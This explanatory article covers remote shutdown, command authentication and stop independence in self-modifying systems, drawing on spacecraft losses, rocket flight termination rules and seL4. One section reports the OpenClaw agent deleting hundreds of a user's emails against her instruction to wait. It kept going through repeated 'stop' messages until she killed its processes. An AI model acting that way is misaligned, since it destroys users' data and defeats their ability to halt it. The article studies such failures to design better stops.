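# Remote shutdown and command authentication in autonomous systems that modify their own software

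## What a remote stop consists of, and how software changes itself

A remote stop lets someone at a distance halt a machine or a running program. Rocket ranges, railways, robot makers and companies that run AI agents all depend on some form of it. It is used together with command authentication, which means checking that a command comes from someone entitled to give it, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not an old command sent again. Engineers developed most of the methods for machines whose software changed rarely, and only when a technician changed it. Many machines now download updates overnight or go on learning after delivery, and some AI agents edit their own code. Within months of passing its tests, a remote stop may depend on software quite different from the version tested.

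To stop a factory lathe, someone presses a red button, which opens a circuit and cuts power to the motor. If that person is twenty kilometres away, the stop also depends on a radio, a computer and some cryptography, any of which can fail.

### The stop path

A hypothetical unmanned survey boat, eight metres long, maps the seabed off a busy coast. An operator on shore gives it orders by radio. Its main computer steers the boat, and also fetches and installs patches to its own navigation software without waiting for a technician. Similar boats exist. *Autonomous Shipping Strength in Diversity*, a bulletin from the law firm HFW, reports that Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has approved the Fugro Vaquita, an uncrewed vessel belonging to the Dutch survey company Fugro.

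Suppose the operator sees the boat heading for a group of swimmers and sends a stop command, an order to halt. The stop path is everything that must work between the operator's decision to stop the boat and the boat coming to a stop. In this example, it has five links.

A remote stop begins with the operator, who has to know that something is wrong before ordering one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies to machinery from January 2027, requires that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine have a complete and accurate view of what it is doing in its working area. The regulation excludes seagoing vessels, but the same reasoning applies to them. The order travels over a channel, in this case a radio link that fades behind headlands, to the receiver, which consists of the antenna, the radio set and the program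 that turns the signal into a command. The boat then has to check who sent the command. The regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to signals from the intended control units. Finally, a part such as a relay between the battery and the propeller motor cuts power or motion.

A remote stop works only if all five links work. If each link works 99% of the time and the links fail independently, the whole path works 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time, so about one stop command in twenty fails.

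In the cheapest design, the main computer decodes the radio signal, checks the sender and switches the relay, so stopping the boat depends on the same computer that steers it and patches its own software. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, calls for a means of overriding the navigation system that is simple to operate, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. The code, in effect since July 2026, is voluntary and covers cargo ships, though the IMO invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to vessels under 500 gross tonnage. For a boat this small, national rules may matter more, such as Britain's Workboat Code. Riviera's *Updated Workboat Code provides guidance on remotely operated vessels* reports that the third edition expects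 risk assessments that consider loss of power, control, steering and connection, and a plan for getting the boat into a safe state.

### Signatures, codes, nonces and replays

A digital signature lets the boat check who sent a command. The operator signs the command with a private key that nobody else holds, and the boat verifies the signature with the matching public key, as LinuxSecurity's *Security Dictionary* explains. A boat that stores only the public key can verify signatures but cannot make them.

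The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *message authentication code (MAC)* as a cryptographic checksum that detects both accidental and intentional changes to data. The sender and receiver use the same secret key, so anyone who can check a code can also produce one.

Signatures and MACs do not by themselves protect against replayed messages. An eavesdropper who records a signed "resume" order on Monday can broadcast it again on Thursday, and the signature will still verify because the message is unchanged. The usual remedy is a nonce, which NIST describes as a time-varying value with a negligible chance of repeating, such as a fresh random number, a timestamp, a sequence number or a combination of these. The operator's console includes the nonce in the signed part of the message. If the boat has already acted on order number 4,117, it discards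 any later order with the same number.

### Stop categories and the safe state

Once a genuine command reaches the relay, the machine can stop in one of three ways defined by IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains all three. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has braked to a controlled standstill, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled standstill but leaves the power on afterwards, as Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* specifies for that company's robot arms.

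Cutting power at once is often not the safest way to stop a machine. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint brakes as hard as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. Heavy machines also keep moving after the power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of the work zone while a machine coasts down. According to a manual from the motor maker JVL that cites the clause, the standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, not 2, depending on a risk assessment, and to override every other function in every mode. European law also requires an emergency stop to stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one.

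On the survey boat, a category 0 stop stops the propeller and lets the boat drift on the tide. A category 1 stop first halts the boat with reverse thrust, then lets it drift. A category 2 stop would protect the boat best, because the thrusters would hold it in place. It would also depend most on software, because the boat needs working satellite positioning and navigation software to hold its position.

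The safe state is the condition a system should be in after a stop, and it is not always "off". If the engines are cut in flight, an airliner becomes a glider and a four-rotor drone falls. The safe state for both is on the ground, and they need power, steering and working software until they have landed. (Range officers do destroy errant rockets in flight, because they judge falling debris to be the lesser harm.) A chemical reactor may hold a mixture that gives off heat as it reacts. Cutting power to the whole unit stops the stirrer and the cooling pump but not the reaction, so the contents get hotter and the vessel may burst. The safe state there has the feed valve shut and the cooling running. Closing a valve can also be unsafe. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a valve that closes without cause on the outlet of a production separator,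 a vessel that separates the fluids coming from an oil well. If the inflow continues, the fluids have nowhere to go.

In shipping, a fallback state is a predefined condition that an autonomous ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. The IMO code allows for several fallback states, and more than one independent state should be available at any time if the risk assessment shows a need. Electrical power should last through the fallback, and the anchor should work by remote or automatic activation. The survey boat might drift with its lights on in open water, but lie at anchor when there are rocks to leeward. A "stop" command alone does not specify which state to enter, so someone has to decide beforehand or leave the choice to software on board.

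### Missed stops and false stops

A stop can go wrong in two ways. In a missed stop, which process engineers call a failure on demand, the system does not stop despite a genuine stop command or a condition that should trigger a stop. In a false stop, which they call a spurious trip, the system halts though no authorised person ordered it and no hazard required it.

Many design choices reduce either missed stops or false stops but increase the other. The classic emergency-stop button sits in a circuit that always carries current, and pressing it breaks the circuit. A broken wire therefore causes a false stop, which designers prefer to a button that has failed unnoticed. Adding a second shutdown device involves a similar trade-off. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) shows that when either device can stop the process alone, the chance of failing on demand falls from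 3.3% with one device to 0.14% with two, but the rate of false stops doubles because there are twice as many parts whose failure causes one. If both devices must agree, the trade-off reverses. False stops become rarer, but the chance of a missed stop doubles, as Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* points out.

More hardware can buy some of both. Suppose a system has n devices and stops when k of them call for it. Lundteigen and Rausand show that it tolerates n − k devices that fail to respond and k − 1 devices that trip falsely. Two out of three therefore tolerates one fault of each kind. Their formulas also show where the benefit runs out. Let λ be the rate at which one device trips falsely, β the share of those trips that hit all the devices through a common cause, and T the repair time. If any one of three devices can stop the system, it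 stops falsely at a rate of 3λ. If two must agree, the rate is about

6[(1 − β)λ]²T + βλ.

With invented figures of one false trip per device every ten years, a 5% share of trips with a common cause, and a one-day repair, the any-of-three design stops falsely about once every three years and the two-of-three design about once every two centuries. Nearly all of the two-of-three design's false stops come from the βλ term, which covers trips with a shared cause. A faulty patch sent to all three devices on the same night is a shared cause, and voting does not protect against it. The Kenexis figure of 0.14% for missed stops also depends on how often devices fail together, since it is roughly what the textbook formula gives for two devices that never do.

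Radio also introduces trade-offs. The survey boat can halt whenever it loses contact with shore, an idea derived from the dead-man's switch. If the time limit is two seconds, the boat will stop behind every headland, but raising it to ten minutes lets the boat travel a long way with nobody in charge. Similarly, a strict check of the sender keeps out forged stop commands but also rejects a genuine command that carries last month's key.

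False stops can cause harm, although IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes them as safe failures. An airbag that goes off on a clear road, for example, is itself a hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand list other effects of false stops: lost production, strain on equipment, added danger during the restart, and a loss of confidence in the safety system. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, requires engineers to specify a false-stop rate, but *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) finds that many are unfamiliar with that rate and focus on failures on demand. For a remote stop, the loss of confidence may be the worst effect, because an operator who has twice had to send a launch out to a boat that stopped needlessly has a good reason to lengthen the time limit.

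### How software changes itself

Here, a system modifies itself when it makes or installs a change to its own code, settings, stored instructions, tools or learned weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The survey boat counts as self-modifying even when its manufacturer supplies every patch, because the boat installs them.

Research on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools, uses a narrower idea. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent system as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W). Γ is the architecture that fixes the flow of control, ψ the underlying model, C the context of prompts and memory, and W the set of tools. A self-evolving strategy is a function f that takes the present system, the record τ of what it has just done and the feedback r it received, and returns a changed system:

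Π′ = f(Π, τ, r).

Self-modification can change any of the four parts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) divides the field in nearly the same way, into changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow. Gao and colleagues count an update only if it comes from the agent's experience and lasts beyond the current task, and they also want the agent to have some way to explore or learn on its own initiative. These conditions exclude too much for the purpose of stopping a machine, because a manufacturer's patch can break a stop just as thoroughly even though it does not come from the boat's experience.

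In ordinary machines, software can also change plain settings, and any software can copy itself. The table gives a real example of each kind of change and its equivalent on the survey boat.

| What changes | A real case | Who wrote the change | On the survey boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | In the AutoTune mode of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, a drone makes small test movements and the autopilot saves new control values | The system, through a fixed routine | Steering values for a heavier sonar |
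| Code | In December 2023 Tesla altered its driver-assistance software on about two million cars by over-the-air update | The manufacturer | A navigation patch |
| Learned weights | Google's Gboard keyboard improves its word predictions by training on users' phones | A learning process | An obstacle detector retrained on last week's images |
| Stored instructions | Forge, a 2026 research system, changes the memory of AI agents | The system | A note to avoid the harbour mouth at low tide |
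| Tools | Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the game Minecraft, writes small programs and keeps them for reuse | The system | A script for planning survey lines |
| Copies | The Morris worm of 1988 copied itself onto thousands of computers | The system | A second navigator running on a server ashore |

The stored-instructions row is the easiest to overlook. The Forge paper, which *EvoDisco* (2026) cites among work on agent memory, has "no weight updates" in its title. An inspector who compared the model file before and after the agent's notes changed would find no difference, yet the agent may behave differently because it reads those notes before it acts.

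Who or what writes a change largely determines who could have checked it. The author of a manufacturer's patch can read, test and sign it. When engineers retrain a model, they choose the data and the objective, but the training process sets a great many weights that no reviewer can read like code. Some systems write their own changes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research agent from 2025, does with its own program. A person or another program may be the first to read such a change, or nobody may read it. One night's download to the survey boat could easily include both a vendor's code and a retrained detector.

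The European Union regulation requires manufacturers to prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or its operators make them. This requirement expressly covers the learning phase. Machines must also collect evidence of any modification to their installed software. The manufacturer has to work out which changes are hazardous, which is hard when a change does not modify the stop itself.

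## How a software change can disable a stop nobody touched

Suppose the survey boat keeps its list of accepted public keys in a file on the same disk as its sea charts. The navigation software downloads a bigger set of charts, runs out of space and deletes old files to make room, including the key file. The next stop command from shore arrives undamaged, but the boat rejects it because it has no key to check the signature against. Nothing in the chart update mentions stopping, so a reviewer could read all of it and miss the problem.

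The key file is a hidden dependency, meaning that the stop path needs it but whoever makes a change does not know that. It was hidden from the author of the chart downloader, although the author of the radio program knew about it.

Three spacecraft were lost after small errors of this general kind, and their records are detailed enough to follow step by step. People wrote all the changes, so the cases bear on self-modification only by analogy. Data written to the wrong address does the same damage whether a person or a machine wrote it, but the losses don't show how often a machine would make that mistake. No one was trying to stop these spacecraft, but their controllers lost all ability to command them, so a stop command would also have failed.

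### Viking 1

NASA's Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars in July 1976 for a planned ninety-day mission and was still sending pictures and weather data six years later. By then one of its two command receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, whose narrow beam had to point at Earth. A program in the lander's computer pointed the antenna using stored parameters. Every command to the lander and every signal from it therefore depended on that program, as Mudgway points out in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (1983).

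The Viking 1 lander's batteries were wearing out, and specialists advised discharging them to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. On 19 November 1982, a station in Australia transmitted a new charging sequence. The lander should then have sent a signal, but none came. The controllers suspected that low voltage had tripped a protective switch, and spent the first week trying to close it. Then they discovered that the new sequence had overwritten the antenna parameters, so the computer was using battery settings to point the antenna. It still moved the antenna on schedule, but the beam would cross Earth only by chance.

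A newsletter from AMSAT, the amateur-radio satellite organisation, reports that the lander checked the new commands for errors and found none before the controllers told it to use them. It also reports that earlier software changes had left the controllers' map of the lander's memory out of date. A newsletter is a weak source for these details, but if they are right, the error check worked as intended and could not have helped, because the commands were genuine and unaltered.

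Since January 1982, the lander had carried a program that would make it start transmitting on its own if eight scheduled contacts in a row, about two months' worth, passed without a command from Earth. Engineers had added the program in case the last receiver failed. But the lander's other antenna could only receive, so the automatic signal also had to go through the high-gain antenna, aimed with the same parameters. Listeners on Earth heard nothing in February 1983.

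That program had already needed a waiver from NASA's rules, which required that controllers be able to switch a spacecraft's transmitter on and off by command. The program was meant for times when no command could get through. The project obtained the waiver by promising that the transmitter would switch itself off in 1996. The engineers reasoned that if the software failed to do that, the lander's nuclear power source would by then be too weak to run the transmitter anyway.

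Meanwhile, the team trying to recover the lander had worked out where its antenna was probably pointing and sent commands at 80 kilowatts, hoping the signal would get in through the edges of the antenna's beam. Three early transmissions were invalid because the team had mistakenly left out a required idle sequence of 256 bits. NASA ended the mission in March 1983. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, said in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that it would listen once more in May for the automatic signal.

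### Phobos 1

The Soviet Union launched the Phobos 1 probe towards Mars in July 1988. At the end of August, controllers sent it a set of commands with one character missing. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission*, the omission produced a command to switch off attitude control, the system that keeps a spacecraft facing the right way.

According to some accounts that the site repeats, the controllers meant to turn on a gamma-ray spectrometer, but the faulty command instead started a routine in read-only memory. In these accounts, technicians had used the routine to test the attitude control before launch and had not had time to erase it. The routine ended by switching the attitude control off, which is harmless on the ground. The Space Review supports part of this, describing the shutdown as something that would be done only in ground testing.

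Pressure from the solar wind then slowly turned the probe until its solar panels no longer faced the Sun, and it missed its next contact on 2 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact*, American experts hoped the probe's wobble would bring its sensors back towards the Sun within three or four weeks, so that the onboard computers could correct the problem. The probe never recovered, and the Soviets gave up that autumn.

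The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Roald Sagdeyev, the head of the institute responsible, blamed the missing character. A case study from Grinnell College objects to such explanations. It argues that human error is at least as predictable as noise in a circuit, so investigators should look for the features of the system that let the error through. The record favours this view. The rules required a ground test of the commands, but the test system was out of action that day, and the probe's own software had too little protection against a fatal command. If the accounts of the test routine are right, the routine had been on board from the start, so a review of every change since launch would also have missed it.

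### Mars Global Surveyor and Magellan

NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the error that ended the orbiter's ten years of operation to a routine update in September 2005. The orbiter had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. Operators updated one setting, the direction of the antenna in an emergency, on each system at a different time and with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but a later memory readout revealed it, and in June 2006 the operators tried to make the copies match. Because they specified the wrong memory addresses, the correction disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna's emergency pointing direction.

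The damage did not show for five months. On 2 November 2006 it came out in a chain:

1. A routine command turned the solar panels away from the Sun to control the temperature. With the limits gone, one panel drove against its mechanical stop.
2. The fault-protection software registered a jammed panel and put the orbiter into contingency mode, its safe state.
3. In that orientation the Sun shone directly on one of the two batteries, which overheated.
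4. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charging short on every orbit.
5. The other battery could not carry the full load alone, and both ran flat, probably within twelve hours.

In contingency mode the antenna pointed away from Earth, so the controllers could not see the problem or correct it. The board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures were inadequate. It also faulted the onboard protection for putting the spacecraft in an orientation that was unsafe for a battery. Budgets and staff had shrunk over the years, but the board found no direct evidence that this had caused the loss.

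In November 1990, while the Magellan probe was mapping Venus by radar, controllers sent it two sets of radar-aiming files too close together, and its computer went into a safe mode. JPL's *Magellan Command Error Cause Lost of Four Mapping Orbits* (1990) reports that the probe switched off its radar, tape recorders and fast transmitter, and pointed its antenna at Earth. It kept sending engineering data at 40 bits per second and resumed its work after about thirteen hours.

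Magellan's safe mode needed certain data to find Earth, and the error left that data intact. Mars Global Surveyor had the same general kind of fallback, but the June correction had damaged the equivalent data months before anyone needed it.

### An agent that deleted its owner's mail

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked hers to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a conversation because the language model can take in only so much text at once. According to Yue, whose diagnosis the software developer Willison (2026) reposted, the instruction to wait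 was lost during compaction. The system itself made this change to its stored instructions, and nobody reviewed the result.

The agent began deleting mail. According to Willison's description of the screenshots, Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to trash old messages. Yue ran to the computer and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), stopped the agent only by killing all the processes on it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its AI incident register, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

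The messages probably failed because OpenClaw halts a task only when a whole message matches a phrase on a list. A test version dated the day after Yue's post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and allowed for trailing punctuation (OpenClaw, 2026). Its release notes do not mention Yue, but they imply that the previous version treated those phrases as ordinary conversation. A later help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also lists "stop don't do anything". The match still has to be exact, since looser matching could halt a task when the owner mentioned, for example, a bus stop.

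OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which dates from after the incident, describes a default mode in which the agent receives an ordinary message only after it finishes its current tool calls, just before it next calls the language model. In other modes, the message waits until the whole task is over. If Yue's agent was in one of those modes, it would have read "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it had finished with the inbox.

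### Five ways a change can break a stop

For a remote stop to work after a software change, the stop path must be intact and the machine must still treat the command as a stop. The command must also take effect in time, lead to a state that is still safe, and reach the activity wherever it now runs. A change can break any one of these conditions alone, so there are five types of failure.

**A software change can overwrite or delete part of the command path.** This happened with Viking 1 and with the survey boat's key file. The less often anyone uses the path, the longer the damage can stay hidden. Viking's controllers noticed at once because they were expecting a signal, but an emergency stop that an operator uses once a year can be broken for most of that year before anyone notices.

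**The command's meaning changes.** On Phobos 1, a missing character changed what a command did. A software update can do the same without altering the command. Suppose order 17 tells the survey boat to stop, and a patch renumbers the orders so that 17 means "hold this heading". The shore console still sends 17, correctly signed and with a fresh nonce. The boat verifies the order and holds its heading, because authentication does not cover what the receiving program does with a genuine order.

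**The stop arrives late or never gets processor time.** Say the boat's obstacle detector has first claim on the processor and uses D milliseconds out of every 100. The program that reads and verifies a stop command needs 30 milliseconds, and gets only what is left over. In the worst case the command arrives just as the detector starts work, and the delay in milliseconds is

30 + D × ⌈30 / (100 − D)⌉,

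where the brackets mean rounding up. With D = 60 the delay is 90 milliseconds. If retraining makes the detector slower, so that D = 95, the delay becomes 600 milliseconds, and with D = 99 it is three seconds. At D = 100 the boat never processes the stop. The new detector may well be better at spotting swimmers, and a test of its accuracy would show only that.

**The old safe state becomes unsafe.** Drifting with the motor off is a reasonable safe state for the survey boat a mile offshore. A patch that improves its position-keeping then lets it survey within thirty metres of a breakwater. The stop still cuts the motor, but now the boat drifts onto the rocks. Mars Global Surveyor is partly an example of this, because its safe state after June 2006 left it unable to communicate with Earth. It is also an example of an overwritten path, so the types can overlap.

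**The activity moves out of the stop command's reach.** If the boat's software starts a second navigator on a server ashore, a command that halts the first one leaves the second running, perhaps still sending out waypoints. OpenClaw has a small version of this problem. According to its help page, an owner who wants to end background processes the agent has started should ask the agent to run a separate kill command. That method works only if the agent is working and responsive. The problem gets harder when the activity spreads over many machines.

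### The general argument and its weak points

Behind these cases is a general argument, with three premises:

1. The stop path shares parts with software that changes.
2. Tests cover only configurations that somebody foresaw.
3. Sooner or later, an unforeseen change reaches a shared part in a way that matters.

If all three are true, a machine can pass every test and still miss a stop later on.

A designer can give the stop its own receiver, power supply and relay instead of sharing them with the rest of the system. Where this works, a software change elsewhere can't disable the stop through a shared part, so isolation is the most direct remedy. But isolation is hard to maintain, as two spacecraft show. Viking 1 landed with two receivers, but by the end its last receiver and its backup transmission both depended on one pointing program. On Mars Global Surveyor, an attempt to keep duplicate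 systems matched caused the damage.

Testers can skip most configurations only if they know which changes affect the stop. Thirty optional changes, each present or absent, can combine in about a billion ways. If only three of them affect anything the stop uses, eight tests are enough, but the tester has to know which three and may be unaware of a hidden dependency. Yue's test with a small inbox, for example, showed only how the agent behaved with small inboxes. A mathematical proof has a similar limit, because it covers only configurations that meet its assumptions, and someone has to write those assumptions down.

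Retesting after each change is a better reply because it examines the installed software and doesn't depend on predicting the change's effects. But the test has to exercise whatever the change damaged. In the summer of 2006, Mars Global Surveyor would have passed any check that didn't read back or use its damaged settings. Phobos 1 is a less apt example because controllers skipped a required test that might have saved it.

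The third premise is the most open to doubt. Most changes are harmless, and a list of lost spacecraft is a list of failures, which says nothing about the rate. NASA's tracking network sent 269,500 commands over the life of the two Viking orbiters, and few people have reason to write about the ones that worked. Suppose each change has a probability p of breaking the stop, independently of the others. After N changes, the chance that at least one has broken it is

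1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a machine is patched every night and each patch has a one in a thousand chance of disabling the stop (an invented figure), the chance that at least one patch has disabled it is 31% after one year and 52% after two. If the risk per patch stays constant, this total keeps climbing towards certainty. If engineers learn from their mistakes and the risk per patch halves every year, the total levels off at about 52% however long the machine runs.

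Self-modification could raise or lower p, the chance that a given change disables the stop. A system that edits its own memory can check what is stored there now, whereas Viking's controllers apparently relied on an old chart. But it may also install changes that nobody else has read. It can also make N, the number of changes, very large, since an agent that rewrites its own notes many times a day can make as many changes in weeks as nightly patching makes in a year. Even a small p then adds up. The dependable way to make p zero is to put the parts that the stop needs where the changes cannot reach them.

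## A stop that does not depend on the software it stops

A stop is independent if no change to the main software can alter whether it works. To put that exactly, let W(m, e) be 1 if a stop command halts the machine in time when the main software is m and the circumstances are e (battery charge, weather, position and so on), and 0 if it does not. The stop is independent if

W(m, e) = W(m′, e)

for all circumstances e and for any two programs m and m′ that the machine could run, including faulty and malicious ones.

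If the condition holds, a test that the stop passed with last year's navigation software remains valid after tonight's patch, so nobody has to test a billion combinations of changes. An independent stop can still be unreliable. A relay welded shut gives W = 0 for every program, so it meets the condition even though it never works. A patch may also make the dangerous values of e more common without changing W, for example by taking the survey boat closer to a breakwater.

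Independence can be physical, logical or informational. A physically independent stop has its own power, radio and actuator (the part that cuts power or motion). On the survey boat, this could be a sealed box with a battery and an antenna that opens the propeller relay even if the main computer has burned out. A logically independent stop may run on the same computer as the navigation software, but the navigation software cannot write to its memory or take its processor time. An informationally independent stop does not rely on what the main software reports. If the sealed box must also cut the motor when the boat leaves its survey area, but gets the boat's position from the navigation computer, it lacks this independence. When that position is wrong by two kilometres, the box may not cut the motor, even though its battery, radio and relay all work.

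### How a rocket range stops a rocket

A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket that threatens people on the ground, usually by splitting its tanks with explosives or shutting off its engines. US test ranges share a standard for these systems, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025). It requires the system to work independently of every other system on the vehicle, and no failure elsewhere may prevent it from functioning.

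A typical system has two receivers, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. Their outputs bypass the guidance computer and go to the devices that arm the explosives. Engineers mount the two sets of equipment as far apart as they can, ideally on opposite sides of the rocket, so that one fire or impact does not destroy both. To guard against false stops, a receiver must process a valid "arm" command before it accepts "terminate". Ranges can encrypt both commands.

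Some of the smaller rules in RCC 319 reverse ordinary engineering practice. The standard forbids any fuse that could disable the termination system during an errant flight, although fuses protect most electronics. A component that fails its own self-test must report the failure and keep working. The circuits that send status data to the ground must tolerate a five-minute short circuit without affecting the critical circuits, so that the rest of the vehicle cannot disable the termination system through the data connection.

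Despite this separation, the termination system may share a connection with the vehicle for arming, status data or engine shutdown. It may also use the same fuel valves as the propulsion system if the control circuits are electrically isolated. Sharing any other component requires approval from the range's safety office and a demonstration that it does not reduce reliability.

The command also has to reach a rocket that may be tumbling. RCC 319 requires a signal at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about 16 times the power, over 95% of the sphere of directions around the vehicle. Radio power in open space falls with the square of distance, so a receiver with this margin could still pick up the command from four times as far away. An older federal rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Command control system requirements* (2008), also required a margin of 6 decibels,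 a factor of four in power, under worst-case conditions. Viking 1 was lost because it relied on a program to point its antenna. The antennas that receive the shutdown command need no such program because they cover nearly every direction.

Some systems also destroy the rocket if the signal disappears. The receiver starts a timer when a steady tone or regular message stops arriving. The time limit depends on the vehicle's performance, because a faster rocket can reach a town sooner. A drop in battery voltage can trigger the same response, which must happen while the equipment still has enough power to act.

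A missing signal may only mean that one receiver has broken, so designers can link the two receivers. Each healthy receiver sends the other an inhibit signal, and stops sending it when it detects a lost link or low voltage. Without a terminate command, a receiver then fires only if it has detected a fault itself and the other's inhibit signal has gone. This two-out-of-two system for lost signals makes false stops rarer. Either receiver can carry out a genuine terminate command alone, so the pair works as a one-out-of-two system for commands, which makes missed stops rarer.

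### The 0.999 requirement

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, or no more than one failure in a thousand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008) set the same figure for onboard equipment, and the companion rule applied it separately to ground transmitters. If the onboard and ground systems each just meet this requirement and fail independently, a command gets through with probability 0.999² ≈ 0.998, so about one stop command in 500 fails.

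The limit on false stops was much stricter. The chance of the ground system sending an unintended command during a flight had to be below one in ten million. If one rocket in twenty went astray (an invented figure), a ground system that missed one stop command in a thousand would miss a needed stop on about one flight in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit for unintended commands.

Part 450 has since replaced part 417, and the US Federal Aviation Administration now handles all commercial launch licensing under it (FAA, 2026). Part 450 still requires a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence for what it calls a highly reliable flight safety system. It also allows an operator to use a "reduced reliability" system where a foreseeable failure would cause, on average, between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties in areas outside the operator's control (Federal Register, 2025).

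Too few rockets are lost for engineers to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand directly. RCC 319 therefore treats the requirement as met if the components follow its design rules and pass its tests, and the whole system passes further checks before flight. The figure is thus a prediction, and it holds only for the configuration that engineers tested. Any modification to an approved system needs prior permission. A change elsewhere on the vehicle can also force engineers to requalify the termination system if it exposes the equipment to more heat, shock or vibration than the tests covered. New guidance software could do this by putting the vehicle on a rougher trajectory, even if the software exchanges no data with the termination system.

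### One destruct command that worked and one that worked late

On 15 June 1993 a Minuteman I missile went off course shortly after launch from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and the Air Force blew it up. *Debris From Destroyed Missile Sparks Fire* (Hugen and Morrison, 1993) reported that the range safety officer had decided the missile could not meet its objective. The stop worked, but the smouldering debris started a 500-acre brush fire on the base. Smoke prompted a voluntary evacuation order for Casmalia, a town of about 200 people, and the fire closed a railway line, but nobody was hurt. In November 2023, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, the same range ended the flight of an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific, and the debris fell towards open water.

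SpaceX's Starship first flew on 20 April 2023. It left its expected trajectory, and its onboard safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay" (FAA, 2023). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the delay at about 40 seconds and said the rocket needed longer explosive cord to open its tanks.

RCC 319 notes that most ranges accept up to 250 milliseconds between a command and the termination action. That limit covers only the time until the charges fire, so a system could meet it and still leave the rocket intact. In Starship's case, the command arrived, but the actuator, the last link in the stop path, was too weak for the vehicle. A stop path that is independent of the software can still fail this way. When the FAA (2023) closed the investigation, it listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system and tighter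 control of changes.

### Termination without a radio command

Starship's destruct command came from an autonomous flight termination system on the rocket. Such a system compares the vehicle's position and speed with limits that engineers load before launch, and ends the flight if the rocket crosses them, flies erratically or starts to break up. It does not depend on a ground transmitter, a radio link or an officer's reaction time, so a lost radio command cannot prevent the stop.

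In exchange, the decision to stop now depends on software. RCC 319 requires an independent team to verify and validate that software, forbids undocumented features, and requires the same process for every later modification. Designers have to allow for a single flipped bit in memory, a processor that jumps to the wrong instruction, and a flood of random data from another device. A second unit does not help if it runs the same faulty program. The standard therefore requires that no credible software fault be able to disable both units, and suggests a separate circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working normally.

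The system also needs the rocket's position. If it relied entirely on the guidance computer, the same error that sent the rocket off course could make it appear to be on course. RCC 319 requires at least two adequate and independent tracking sources. One may be the inertial navigation unit that the rocket steers by, which calculates position from acceleration and rotation. After every critical event, however, the system must check that unit against an independent source before using it again. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) had a similar rule for guidance data used in any decision to end a flight. Interruptions in tracking may last no more than three seconds. A rocket moving at two kilometres a second covers six kilometres in that time, so the flight limits must allow for that distance.

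Under RCC 319, an autonomous system can replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Otherwise the two can operate together, which protects against a fault in either.

### Separation inside one computer

Small machines often have no room for a second computer, but they can instead run the stop and the main software on one processor, isolated so that neither can interfere with the other. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the programme's test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

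Engineers rebuilt parts of the helicopter's software around seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A program running on seL4 can use a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token, for that resource. The developers of seL4 proved mathematically that its code matches its specification, and used a computer to check the proof. They also proved that a program cannot alter memory it has no authority to change.

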